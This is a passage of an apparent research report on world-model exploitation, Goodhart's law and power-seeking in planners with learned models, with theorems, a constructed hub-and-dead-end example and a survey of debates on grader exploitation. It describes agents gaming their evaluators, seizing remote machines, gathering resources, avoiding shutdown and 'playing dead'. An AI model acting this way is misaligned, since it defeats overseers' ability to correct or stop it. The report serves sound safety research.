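Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable when people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. For a planner, the goal is the true return and the measure is the predicted return.

The optimiser's curse is an example of regressional Goodhart, where the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest of the four types of Goodhart to beat, by using Bayes' rule.

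In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the fitted model was too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or because the process itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, whose relationship with height is different above the atmospheric boundary layer. A world model trained on a robot arm moving through empty air might similarly predict that the arm will pass through a table. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

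Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a system breaks a correlation that held while people only observed it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a program that learns to score answers partly by length, because informative answers are often long. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better. A dynamics model can make this mistake if its data come from someone who acted on information missing from the model's inputs. Drivers brake when they see a hazard, so a model whose inputs omit hazards may learn that braking leads to collisions. Choosing actions at random during data collection removes this error.

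Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, so a planner that searches a fixed model in an environment without other agents does not produce it, although someone who tampered with the training data could. A learned dynamics model therefore mainly produces regressional and extremal failures, as well as causal ones if the data record somebody else's decisions.

Extremal errors matter most for the *imitate* hypothesis, because a single one, such as a missed wall, can add a whole region of nonexistent options to the model. If errors varied independently from plan to plan, the planner would choose the same side for most goals only if the model contained many more plans on that side.

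### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

The optimiser's curse concerns averages, so it doesn't settle whether an imperfect model could still never rank two policies in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied the equivalent question for reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

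Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each room at 1. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom, the reward never reverses the owner's ranking of two combinations. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer those two rooms cleaned.

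Even the first reward is hackable if policies can act randomly. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another cleans all three rooms with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing. The attic policy earns more of the robot's reward (1 against 0.8) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 1.2). Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions avoid such reversals only if they rank every pair of policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally.

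*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition functions instead. T and T̂ are exploitable, relative to a reward function and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T̂(π′) > J_T̂(π).

Skalse and colleagues' proof does not carry over to this case because a policy's return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof is instead based on how the true and predicted returns change as the policy changes.

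Suppose a policy has two adjustable action probabilities, p and q. Near the current policy, the true return rises by 1 per unit of p and does not depend on q, while the predicted return rises by 1 per unit of either. Raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by 0.02 then increases the true return by 0.01 but reduces the predicted return by 0.01, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair.

A small change to the policy can raise the return in the model and lower it in the environment whenever the gradients of the two returns point in different directions. (A gradient lists how fast the return rises with each action probability.) Avoiding such reversals throughout a region of policies requires the gradients to point in the same direction at every policy in it. In a finite MDP, a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the gradients agree throughout even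 a small region, that agreement extends to the rest of the policy space. The model and the environment must then rank all policies identically.

Theorem 1 combines these cases. It requires a policy set that contains an open set, meaning that some policy's action probabilities can all vary slightly in any direction without leaving the set. If the true and predicted returns each differ between some policies, and they do not rank all policies identically, then the set contains a reversed pair. Corollary 1 applies this to transition models. Corollary 2 covers the set of all stationary policies (those that depend only on the current state), the set of nearly deterministic policies, and the set of policies within any fixed margin of optimal, so considering only good policies does not rule out reversed pairs.

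The theorem shows that if a model ranks policies incorrectly, it must rank some worse policy above a better one. The model's ranking mistakes cannot all be ties between policies that differ in value. The theorem assumes that the rankings differ, so it does not show that every inaccuracy in the model matters.

The theorem also does not cover a planner that compares a fixed list of action sequences, because a finite list contains no open set. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite policy set always allows an imperfect but informative reward with no reversals, subject to a minor condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects. Transition models have no matching guarantee, but the counterexample is reassuring because every model ranks its three policies correctly, so no imperfect model can rank them differently. One policy earns a reward at every step wherever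 it goes, another never earns any, and the third always falls between them.

### Wrong dynamics and wrong rewards

Proposition 3 shows that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. In a reversed pair, policy π has the higher return in the real environment, but π′ has the higher return in the model. We can define a new reward R′ that gives each state-action pair the number of discounted visits π′ makes to it in the real environment, minus the number π makes. Under R′, π′ beats π in the real environment by the sum of the squares of these differences, which is positive. An agent with accurate dynamics and the reward R′ would therefore make the same mistake about this pair.

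The converse is false. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes action *a*, in any state, and another gives 1 whenever it takes action *b*. The two rank "always *a*" and "always *b*" in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But errors in the dynamics don't affect either return, because each depends only on the actions and not on the states they lead to.

Even if most rewards favour keeping options open, Proposition 3 doesn't imply that most exploiting planners do so. The proposition matches a planner with a wrong model to an agent with a wrong reward, R′, but R′ reproduces the model's ranking of only one pair of policies. R′ is also built from that pair, not drawn from an orbit of shuffled rewards.

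### The safe horizon

Some reversals are too small to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines T and T̂ as ε-exploitable if some pair is reversed and both the true and the predicted gap exceed ε. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action. This distance is the greatest amount by which they can disagree about the probability of any set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε-exploitation is impossible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

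H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so the effective horizon is H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.91. The tolerance ε = 1 equals the maximum reward for one step, and the maximum return is 11. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and the same tolerance would require δ to be about 0.0001.

The proof bounds the difference between any single policy's predicted and true returns. For an effective horizon h, the maximum error is B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), which equals 1 when h = 11 and δ = 0.01. A reversal with both gaps above ε requires the two policies' errors to total more than 2ε, so it cannot happen if B is at most ε. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derived this bound, improving on a standard result that was uninformative at the large discount factors common in reinforcement learning.

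A two-state example shows that any longer horizon can be unsafe. The agent earns 1 per step in state X and nothing in state Y, which it can never leave. In the real environment, action *a* keeps it in X, while action *b* has a 1% chance of sending it to Y. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing *a* has a true return of 11 and always choosing *b* has a true return of 10, but the model predicts the reverse. At any longer horizon, the true and predicted gaps between the two returns both exceed 1.

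This guarantee is hard to obtain in practice because δ is a maximum over all states and actions, while training usually minimises an average error. In a deterministic environment, one wrongly predicted transition makes δ equal to 1, even if the planner never reaches it. The formula then gives H = 1 + ε, or two steps for ε = 1. The two-room environment is deterministic, so a model of it with one wrong transition has the shortest possible safe horizon.

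The bound can also greatly overestimate the largest reversal. In two three-state examples with γ = 0.9, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52.

### From a misranked pair to the chosen plan

A planner can have an exploitable model and still choose the best policy. Suppose the true order of three policies, from best to worst, is A, B, C and the model's order is A, C, B. The model misranks B and C, but the planner still picks A. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, noting that a hackable reward is far from guaranteeing hacking. They also note that their definition counts policies that score badly on the proxy but are excellent under the true reward. An optimiser is unlikely to find such policies; an agent learning to wash dishes, for example, probably won't solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that their condition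 for a safe proxy is too restrictive and that a definition of reward hacking should instead set a threshold for the true reward.

Even with a safe horizon, the planner can lose more than ε. Suppose the model gives both actions in state X a 1% chance of leading to Y, when *a* actually has no risk and *b* has a 2% risk. No prediction is off by more than 0.01, so an effective horizon of 11 is still safe for ε = 1. But the model predicts the same return for both actions, and a planner that happens to choose *b* gets 9.17 instead of 11, a loss of 1.83. This case falls outside the definition of ε-exploitation because the predicted gap between the two actions is zero.

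*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that when a model is estimated from data, planning over a shorter horizon than the true one can produce a better policy. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) explains why with a bound that applies to any restriction on the policies a planner considers. The chosen policy's loss is at most the return lost by excluding better policies, plus twice the largest error in predicted return among the policies that remain. A tighter restriction raises the first term and can lower the second. In the paper's tests on random ten-state environments, intermediate discount factors worked best, and the best discount factor rose with the amount of data. Mixing random actions into planning and using simpler policies had similar effects.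 But a planner with a shorter horizon also gives less weight to distant options, real or not, so shortening the horizon to reduce exploitation of model errors could also change power-seeking.

None of these results establishes whether the misranked policies lead to more or less real power. State X has more POWER than state Y because an agent in X can stay or leave, while an agent in Y has no choice. If the reward is in X and the model swaps the two actions, the planner chooses *b* and eventually gets stuck in Y. This is displacement, since a planner with accurate dynamics would have stayed in X. If the reward is in Y instead, a planner with the same wrong model chooses *a*, expecting to reach Y, and stays in X for ever with both options open. An accurate planner would have gone to Y and lost those options. The same error reduces real power for one goal and preserves it for the other, so its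 overall effect depends on how often each kind of goal occurs.

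## One planner with a wrong model: a worked example

In the two-state example, the same error trapped the planner under one goal and kept its options open under another. If we draw goals at random in a small environment, we can count how often each happens. We can then compare those counts with what the power-seeking theorems predict, provided the theorems apply to a planner whose model is wrong.

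### Replacing T with T̂ in the theorems

The theorems still apply, because their proofs don't assume that the transition function describes a real environment. Turner and colleagues start from a "rewardless MDP", with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function. They use these and a discount factor to define visit distributions, then add a distribution over reward functions to define POWER and orbits. We can therefore replace T with the learned model T̂, and the real states with the set Ŝ of states that the model can predict. Where T̂ has the symmetries that the theorems require, a planner that is optimal in T̂ tends to seek modelled power.

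The substitution requires Ŝ to be finite. A neural network usually predicts vectors of real numbers, so one must round its predictions to a grid. The reward function must also give a number to every state in Ŝ, including states that do not exist. Planners that measure the distance between a predicted latent state and a goal meet this condition, since the distance has a value whether or not the predicted state is possible. After the substitution, the permutations shuffle rewards between real and nonexistent states.

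Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for several decision rules weaker than perfect search, including one that draws k outcomes at random and takes the best. A planner that samples plans does something close to this, but the rule draws all outcomes with equal probability, while the planner samples action sequences, and many sequences may lead to the same outcome.

The theorems don't settle what happens when the planner carries out its plan, because it computes its policy in T̂ but acts in T. Related work on shutdown has the same gap. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown will still accept it after a small change to its MDP. They define optimality by the reward the agent actually collects, not the reward it expects. The two rewards differ for a planner with a wrong model,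 and how much real power the planner gains depends on where the model's errors are.

### A hub and a dead end

This example was constructed for this report and is not a published result. An agent starts at a fork. One action takes it to a dead end, d, where it stays forever. The other takes it to a hub, from which it can move to any of three end states and then stay there. It can never return to the fork.

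Each of the four end states (d and the three beyond the hub) has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, while the fork and the hub have zero reward. The planner knows these rewards, searches its model perfectly and maximises average reward over time, so only the end state it reaches matters.

Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are beyond the hub. A planner with an accurate model therefore goes to the hub for 3/4 of goals, a fraction we call the hub's share. The highest of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1) on average, so this planner's average reward is 4/5, or 0.8. The same formula gives POWER in the limit γ = 1, which is 3/4 at the hub (n = 3) and 1/2 at d (n = 1).

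### Displacement by a fixed bonus

Suppose the model has the right dynamics but overestimates the reward at d by a fixed amount b, whatever the goal. The planner now goes to the hub only if the best reward there exceeds R(d) + b. The best of three uniform rewards has density 3m² at the value m, and R(d) is below m − b with probability m − b. Integrating 3m²(m − b) from b to 1 gives the hub's share:

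3/4 − b + b⁴/4, for b between 0 and 1.

A bonus of 0.5 reduces the share of goals for which the planner goes to the hub from 0.75 to about 0.27, and a bonus of 1 reduces it to zero. This is displacement, because for 48% of goals the planner with the 0.5 bonus enters the dead end when an accurate planner would go to the hub. Since the model's dynamics are correct, modelled power equals real power at both places, so the planner is not seeking power in its model either.

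With a bonus of 1, the choice is no longer retargetable, because no rearrangement of the four rewards sends the planner to the hub. It behaves like the procedure that always chooses death in Pac-Man. The smaller bonus has the same effect in some orbits. With probability 0.31, all four rewards lie within 0.5 of one another, and the planner enters the dead end however they are arranged. In the other orbits, at least one arrangement still leads to the hub.

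So far the bonus is an error about reward, but an error in the dynamics can have the same effect. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can happen in agents that update their value estimates with simulated transitions. In the paper's grid environment, BorderWorld, a border of unreachable states surrounds the area where the agent can move. Going west lowers the agent's x-coordinate by one almost everywhere, so a neural network may predict that it does so at the border too. The agent has never visited the predicted state, so its value estimate there is essentially arbitrary. If unvisited states start with high values, the agent may prefer walking into the border to walking to the goal.

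In the hub example, suppose the model adds one nonexistent state beyond d and the planner gives it the same value v under every goal. The hub's share becomes (3/4)(1 − v⁴), which is 0.26 for v = 0.9. The model is wrong about where the agent can go, but the planner still favors d because of a value unrelated to its goal, as with the bonus.

### Nonexistent options that imitate power

Now suppose the model predicts five nonexistent end states beyond d, and the planner evaluates each by its goal. Their rewards are independent and uniform, like those of the other end states. The planner compares nine end states, three of them beyond the hub, so the hub's share falls to 1/3. Modelled power is 6/7 at d, where the agent seems to have six choices including staying, and 3/4 at the hub. Real power at d is still 1/2.

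The planner goes to d for the same reason it usually goes to the hub, which is that most goals have their best outcome there. This example is the smallest version of Thorstad's Dreamland, with Dreamland in the model instead of the environment.

The planner predicts an average reward of 0.9, the expected maximum of nine draws. For 4/9 of goals, the end state it ranks highest is one of the four real ones, and it gets the reward it predicted. For the other 5/9, it goes to d and tries to move on, but the move fails and it stays at d. The reward at d is then 0.45 on average, half that of the end state it ranked highest. The planner therefore obtains an average reward of (4/9)(0.9) + (5/9)(0.45) = 0.65, compared with 0.8 for an accurate planner.

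An option can be nonexistent even if its target state is possible. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain et al., 2024) distinguishes states that don't exist in the environment from real states that the agent cannot reach from where it is. In the paper's test environment, an agent must collect a sword and a shield before fighting a monster, and it cannot drop either item. Once it has the sword, every state without the sword is real but out of reach. The paper examines a planner whose learned generator proposes distant states as intermediate targets. About 3% of the proposals were impossible states, and about 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach.

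The model would make the corresponding error at the fork if it predicted a passage from d to the three real end states beyond the hub. Modelled power at d would then be 4/5, and going to the hub would not be strictly better for any goal. The two routes would tie for 3/4 of goals, so a planner that broke ties at random would go to the hub for only 3/8 of goals. It would again earn 0.65, even though this error adds no new states to the model.

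### Errors that increase real power

If the model places the five nonexistent end states beyond the hub instead of beyond d, the hub's share rises to 8/9. For most goals, the planner is then heading for an end state that doesn't exist, and it ends up with more real power than an accurate planner would.

In general, let the model add h nonexistent end states beyond the hub and k beyond d. All 4 + h + k end states are equally likely to have the highest reward, and the planner reaches 3 + h of them through the hub. The hub's share is therefore

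(3 + h)/(4 + h + k).

This formula holds whenever the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The share exceeds 3/4 only when h is more than three times k. It stays at 3/4 if the errors are in proportion to the real options, such as three beyond the hub and one beyond d. Adding equal numbers on both sides moves it towards 1/2, so a model that adds options without regard to how many really exist tends to weaken the planner's tendency to seek real power.

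The error also does less harm if the agent goes to the hub. When a move to a nonexistent state fails there, the agent can still choose among three real end states, whereas at d it has no alternative. If the agent plans again after the failure, its average reward is about 0.78, only slightly less than the accurate planner's. If it repeated the failed move forever, the average would be 0.4.

The table compares these cases. "Real power entered" is the real POWER at the place the planner chooses, either the hub or d, averaged over goals.

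| Model | Hub's share | Predicted reward | Obtained reward | Real power entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Bonus of 0.5 at d | 0.27 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Bonus of 1 at d | 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five nonexistent states beyond d | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Five nonexistent states beyond the hub | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Two of the hub's end states missing | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

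In every row with an optimistic error, the planner earns less than it predicted. Its real power falls in three of these rows and rises in the other, so the shortfall in earnings does not show whether real power rose or fell.

### What correcting the model reveals

Disguise can appear here only if someone returns the agent from d to the fork for another trial. If they also refit the model to the failed move, and this removes all five nonexistent states beyond d, the hub's share rises from 1/3 back to 3/4.

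For a single goal, disguise means that correcting the model changes the planner's direction, even though its goal and search procedure stay the same. For 5/9 of goals, the state the planner ranks highest does not exist, and for 3/4 of those, the best real state is beyond the hub. So for 5/12 of all goals, the planner enters the dead end before the correction and avoids it afterwards.

The change may also be gradual. If a failed move removes only the nonexistent state the agent tried to reach, the hub's share rises through 3/8, 3/7, 1/2 and 3/5 before it reaches 3/4. With a new random goal and one attempted move per trial, removing all five nonexistent states takes about 14 trials on average. The last state accounts for about five of those trials, because few goals lead the planner to try it.

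It is unclear how quickly a real agent would correct such errors. Aminmansour and colleagues point out that in BorderWorld the planner heads for the places where its model is wrong, so it may eventually learn about the wall. But it can never visit the states beyond the wall, so real experience cannot directly correct their values. Aminmansour and colleagues found that the harm from such values persisted in several standard test problems.

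Another way to correct the planner is to filter out targets the agent can't reach. Zhao and colleagues train a separate network to estimate how many steps the agent needs to reach a proposed target. They train it partly on targets the agent has never reached, pushing the estimate towards infinity for those that are unreachable. The planner then rejects these targets. This reduced the number of plans that relied on impossible targets and improved performance on new tasks.

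At the fork, a filter that caught four of the five nonexistent states beyond d would restore the hub's share to 3/5. If it also wrongly rejected two of the three real end states beyond the hub, the share would fall back to 1/3. A test for disguise therefore needs to check that the correction has not removed real options.

Omissions are harder for the agent to discover by itself. In the last row of the table, the model leaves out two of the hub's three end states, and the planner goes to the hub for half of all goals. It gets exactly the reward it predicted, so nothing prompts it to look for the missing states. If data from elsewhere added them to the model, the hub's share would rise to 3/4. This kind of disguise could last much longer than one that depends on a mistaken prediction about d, because the agent tests that prediction whenever it goes to d and tries to move on.

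Correcting the model can also reduce apparent power-seeking. Removing the five nonexistent states beyond the hub would lower the hub's share from 8/9 to 3/4, so part of the earlier tendency would have come from the error.

### Errors fixed in place and errors that serve any goal

The bonus at d and the nonexistent states beyond it both lead the planner to the same place under most goals. The earlier test for imitation, which varies the goal and records only the first move, would therefore not tell them apart. The bonus is an error fixed in place, adding the same value at d under every goal, while the nonexistent states are errors that serve any goal, because one of them may seem to satisfy whichever goal the planner is given.

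The agent's behaviour after it enters d distinguishes the two errors. With the bonus, it stays there under every goal, whereas with nonexistent options it tries to leave by a move that depends on its goal.

Another test is to multiply all the real rewards by ten and leave the bonus at 0.5. The bonus then matters only a tenth as much, and the hub's share recovers from 0.27 to 0.70. If the planner evaluates nonexistent states by its goal, their rewards also grow tenfold and the share stays at 1/3. A nonexistent state with a constant value, as in BorderWorld, behaves like the bonus in this test. Imitation therefore depends on how the planner values its nonexistent options, as well as on whether the model contains them.

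An error that stays in one place can also produce what looks like power-seeking. A bonus of 1 on one of the hub's end states would send the planner to the hub for every goal. The planner would gain real power each time, but it would go there because of the bonus and not the number of options, so the theorems would not explain its choice.

Errors that serve any goal have a cost that may limit them in capable agents, since they mislead the agent under many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result of this kind. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or either of two such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, one can then recover an estimate of each transition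 probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, a transition with probability 0.5 has an error of at most 0.075. An impossible transition has P = 0, so the bound allows no error, and the recovered model cannot contain a nonexistent move between real states. For a rare transition with P = 0.001, the bound is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard without having learned how likely the transition is.

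Richens and colleagues assume in their theorem that the agent can get from every state to every other. The example violates this assumption, as does any environment with permanent shutdown. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is accurate at the irreversible steps where POWER changes most.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that all rewards are independent, including those of nonexistent states. In practice, a model's nonexistent states would often resemble one another. If the five nonexistent states beyond d always had the same reward, they would count as one option, and the hub's share would be 3/5 instead of 1/3. If their reward always matched d's, adding them would not change the hub's share. Likewise, the three real end states beyond the hub would count as one option if they always had the same reward.

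Designers also choose goals about things they know of. If the reward is 1 for one of the hub's end states and 0 for everything else, the planner goes to the hub even when the model contains five nonexistent states beyond d. Imitation requires a reward that can be high in states nobody had in mind, which is easier to get from a learned reward or a distance between feature vectors than from a list of approved outcomes.

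The example also leaves out chance. Extra states add modelled power only if the planner expects to control which one it reaches. Suppose the model predicts that leaving d would make the agent drift at random among the five nonexistent states forever. The planner would then value leaving d at the average of their rewards instead of the maximum, and the hub's share would be 0.68, slightly below the accurate planner's 0.75.

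When transitions can be random, even a tiny error can greatly change modelled power. Suppose the model wrongly gives an agent in d a 0.1% chance per attempt of escaping to the hub. A planner that maximises average reward ignores the wait, so modelled power at d rises from 1/2 to 4/5. As with the predicted passage, the two routes tie for most goals. At γ = 0.99, however, the wait reduces the value of rewards after the escape by about 91%, and the planner goes to the hub for nearly the same goals as before.

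Gunter and colleagues analyse a similar problem, which they call "playing dead". They prove that if every policy within ε of optimal in an MDP shuts down in fewer than N steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it plays dead. A policy plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which it can escape. An arbitrarily small change to the MDP can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down. If we treat the learned model as the changed MDP, the result gives a reason to expect that a planner will still shut down in its model despite small errors, unless it plays dead. The planner would still have to carry out its policy in the real environment.

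The example also assumes perfect search. Suppose a planner instead samples two action sequences at random, each equally likely to take either branch. Even with an accurate model, it goes to the hub for only half of all goals, so weak search can look like displacement. That fraction approaches 3/4 as the planner samples more sequences.

The example's most important omission may be that errors depend on data. The example places errors wherever they suit the argument, but a learned model tends to be least accurate where it has the least data. If an agent explores by choosing each available move at random, 100 trials give about 50 visits to d and about 17 to each end state beyond the hub. Having many options spreads the data thinly across them, so errors may be most common where real power is high.

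Even unbiased errors then affect the choice. Suppose the model overestimates or underestimates each end state's reward by 0.5, with equal probability and independently for each state and goal. If these errors occur at all four end states, the hub's share stays at 3/4, because they give no state an advantage. If they occur only at the three beyond the hub, the planner favours the overestimated states, as in the optimiser's curse, and the hub's share rises to 0.84. If they occur only at d, the share falls to 0.63. Sparse data beyond the hub would thus strengthen the pull towards real power, as long as the model included all the end states there. If it omitted some, the pull would weaken, and the agent might never discover the missing states.

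## Arguments about what an advanced planner would do with its model's errors

The planner in the worked example had no way to judge whether its model was accurate. A more capable planner could also reason about the model itself, including where it is likely to be wrong. Researchers disagree about whether such a planner would look for its model's errors, ignore them or repair them. Their arguments rest on thought experiments and informal reasoning about designs, with little experimental evidence so far.

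### Plans that fool the evaluation

In 2022 Alex Turner, who had proved the first power-seeking theorems with colleagues, and Garrett Baker argued against building agents that aim for the highest possible evaluation of their plans. They divide such an agent into an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them. The grader may be a person, a separate program or a function inside the agent. An internal grader could use the agent's current beliefs to predict the results of a sequence of actions and return, say, the expected number of diamonds. An agent with this kind of grader is a planner with a learned model.

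Turner and Baker apply the optimiser's curse to an extreme case. Someone choosing among three research projects may underrate one because of a bad mood, and the mistake probably does little harm, but an agent that searches every possible sequence of actions will find the one its grader overrates most. If people do the grading, some sequence may impair their judgement. If a formula counts diamonds, some arrangement of matter may satisfy the formula without being diamond. If the agent predicts the world a hundred years ahead, the search may select the plans for which its predictions are most wrong. Turner and Baker doubt that a Bayesian correction would help, because a wide enough search would also exploit flaws in the prior.

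Turner and Baker illustrate the problem with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. In one version, the boy, whom they call evaluation-child, cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. In the other, value-child cares about working hard and behaving well. At first the two act alike. Then evaluation-child's model of his mother begins to overrate plans that involve the gym teacher, because his mother has a crush on the teacher, and the boy works a little less. As he gets much smarter, he might find that drawing certain symbols on an unused blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, makes his model of her return a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for such a plan, since it involves no work.

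Turner and Baker expect the same failure with goals as simple as petting dogs or moving a strawberry, so they blame the design rather than the choice of goal. In a follow-up, Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of equal intelligence. Turner accepted one exception, which Evan Hubinger had pointed out. A grader that gives 1 to a single specified plan and 0 to every other plan leaves nothing to exploit, although its designers must already know the plan they want.

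### Failing at the task without being harmless

If Turner and Baker are right, an agent built this way to make diamonds will make few of them. That might seem to suggest the agent is too confused to be dangerous. The blackboard plan fits that conclusion, because the symbols affect no one and a boy who spends his days drawing them gains no real power.

Another of their examples, in a footnote, does not fit because the plan would take a great deal of control over the real world. Evaluation-child neglects his schoolwork as badly as before, but he works out how to use the school's computers to put a superintelligence built to persuade his mother to give him the highest score on powerful remote machines.

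The two plans exploit different parts of the evaluation. Let P̂(p) be the outcome the agent predicts from plan p, P(p) the outcome that would really follow, and U the function that scores outcomes. If U is right but P̂(p) differs from P(p), the agent expects something that will not happen, so its attempts to gain real power can fail. An error in U alone does not reduce the agent's ability to gain real power, because the agent still gets the outcome it predicted, even though its designers did not want that outcome.

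An error in P̂ may affect a plan too late to prevent an agent from gaining power. Suppose the agent plans to acquire a large laboratory and then use it to build a machine that cannot work. The plan fails only at the last step, after the agent has acquired the laboratory. If the agent then makes a new plan, it starts from a stronger position. Prediction errors usually grow with the number of steps ahead, so the mistaken predictions in a long plan will often come near the end.

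An agent whose goal concerns only its internal model might still seek real power. A reader of *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, a forum post about planning with learned models, asked whether an advanced AI might be satisfied with arranging a detailed model in its head, as people arrange buildings in SimCity. One reply was that this was possible, but that such an AI could still act in the real world to get more computing power. It would have the same reason as other agents to gather resources and stay switched on.

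### Whether the planner would look for its predictor's errors

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that Turner and Baker had found a problem specific to evaluations. He argued that designers who try to create value-child might get the values slightly wrong, and could end up with a child who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Charles Foster, writing as cfoster0 in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*, answered that every design faces the difficulty of instilling the right goal. Turner and Baker had asked how the agent thinks once it has the goal, and he thought that an agent built to maximise a grader's output works against its own interests.

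Shah replied that an agent that cannot reflect on its grader has no standard by which the grader could be mistaken, so it just maximises the score. An agent that can reflect may have to guard against errors whatever its goal. For example, an agent that values diamonds might think of a cheaper manufacturing process that adds impurities, and would then have to work out whether the product still counts as diamond. Shah argued that one could describe this as a search for errors in the agent's concept of diamonds, much like the search for errors in a grader.

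Foster conceded the point about agents that cannot reflect, and explained that the original claim assumed a grader with two parts, an outcome predictor and a scoring function. The agent treats the scores as correct by definition, but recognises that the predictor can be wrong. How it responds to prediction errors depends on what it maximises. If it maximises U(P(p)), the score of what really happens, acting on an overoptimistic prediction lowers its score, and reflection helps it avoid the error. If it maximises U(P̂(p)), the score of what it predicts, it has an incentive to seek out overoptimistic predictions, and even to study the predictor to exploit it better.

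Shah saw nothing incoherent in the second goal. An agent that wants to believe it has made many diamonds might plan to put electrodes in its brain, but first research neuroscience and consciousness to make sure the plan would not backfire. If so, an agent that welcomes false beliefs about diamonds may still need accurate beliefs about almost everything else, as well as time and resources. By the end of the discussion, Foster still found direct goals more promising, though not obviously so. Shah leaned towards graders for tasks where people do not yet know what they want.

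The cross-entropy method computes only U(P̂(p)), the score of a plan's predicted outcome. It does not study its predictor for errors to exploit, but any correction has to come from outside the search. A more advanced planner might correct its own model if it maximised the score of real outcomes. Observers could not easily tell in advance whether it would, because maximising predicted scores and maximising real ones lead to the same plans wherever the model is accurate.

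### Why a fallible planner might value correction

An agent that maximises the score of real outcomes, and knows that its model may be wrong, can benefit from testing the model before it acts. Suppose the agent must choose between plan A, which is worth 10 if the model is right about it and nothing otherwise, and a familiar plan B, which is worth 6. If it trusts the model completely, it chooses A. If it gives the model an even chance of being right, it expects only 5 from A and chooses B. But suppose it can first test the prediction about A, which lowers its score by 1. Half the time it learns that A works and gets 10, and half the time it learns that A fails and gets 6 from B. That averages 8, or 7 after subtracting 1 for the test, which is more than the 6 it would get from B without testing.

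Testing its model is useful to an agent only if it can still choose between plans afterwards. Doubt about the model therefore gives the agent a reason to keep its options open and avoid shutdown, even if it has a single fixed goal. The power-seeking theorems do not cover this reason, because they compare many goals under known dynamics. An agent that distrusts its model could value real options more than an agent with a perfect model would.

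*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* describes how an agent might allow for its own errors. When two chess programs play each other, both sometimes predict a small advantage for themselves, because each steers towards positions it overrates. An agent could include its own search in its model and learn which kinds of prediction remain reliable when it searches hard. One commenter suggested that a plan could begin with an experiment to find out which of two situations the agent is in. Another compared the process to a corporation that gradually reduces its taxes by trying things and learning from the results, which requires it to stay in business but not to start with a perfect model.

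In a related argument, Turner said that an agent that can foresee the results of its own planning methods would expect a search over all plans to produce misleading ones, and so would search more selectively. A reader objected that the agent decides what counts as misleading, and a plan that its programmers regard as a trick might seem to the agent to be a clever idea. This objection has force when the scoring function is wrong, since reflection then gives the agent no reason to reject the plan, but it has much less force when the prediction is wrong, because the agent will not get the outcome it wanted.

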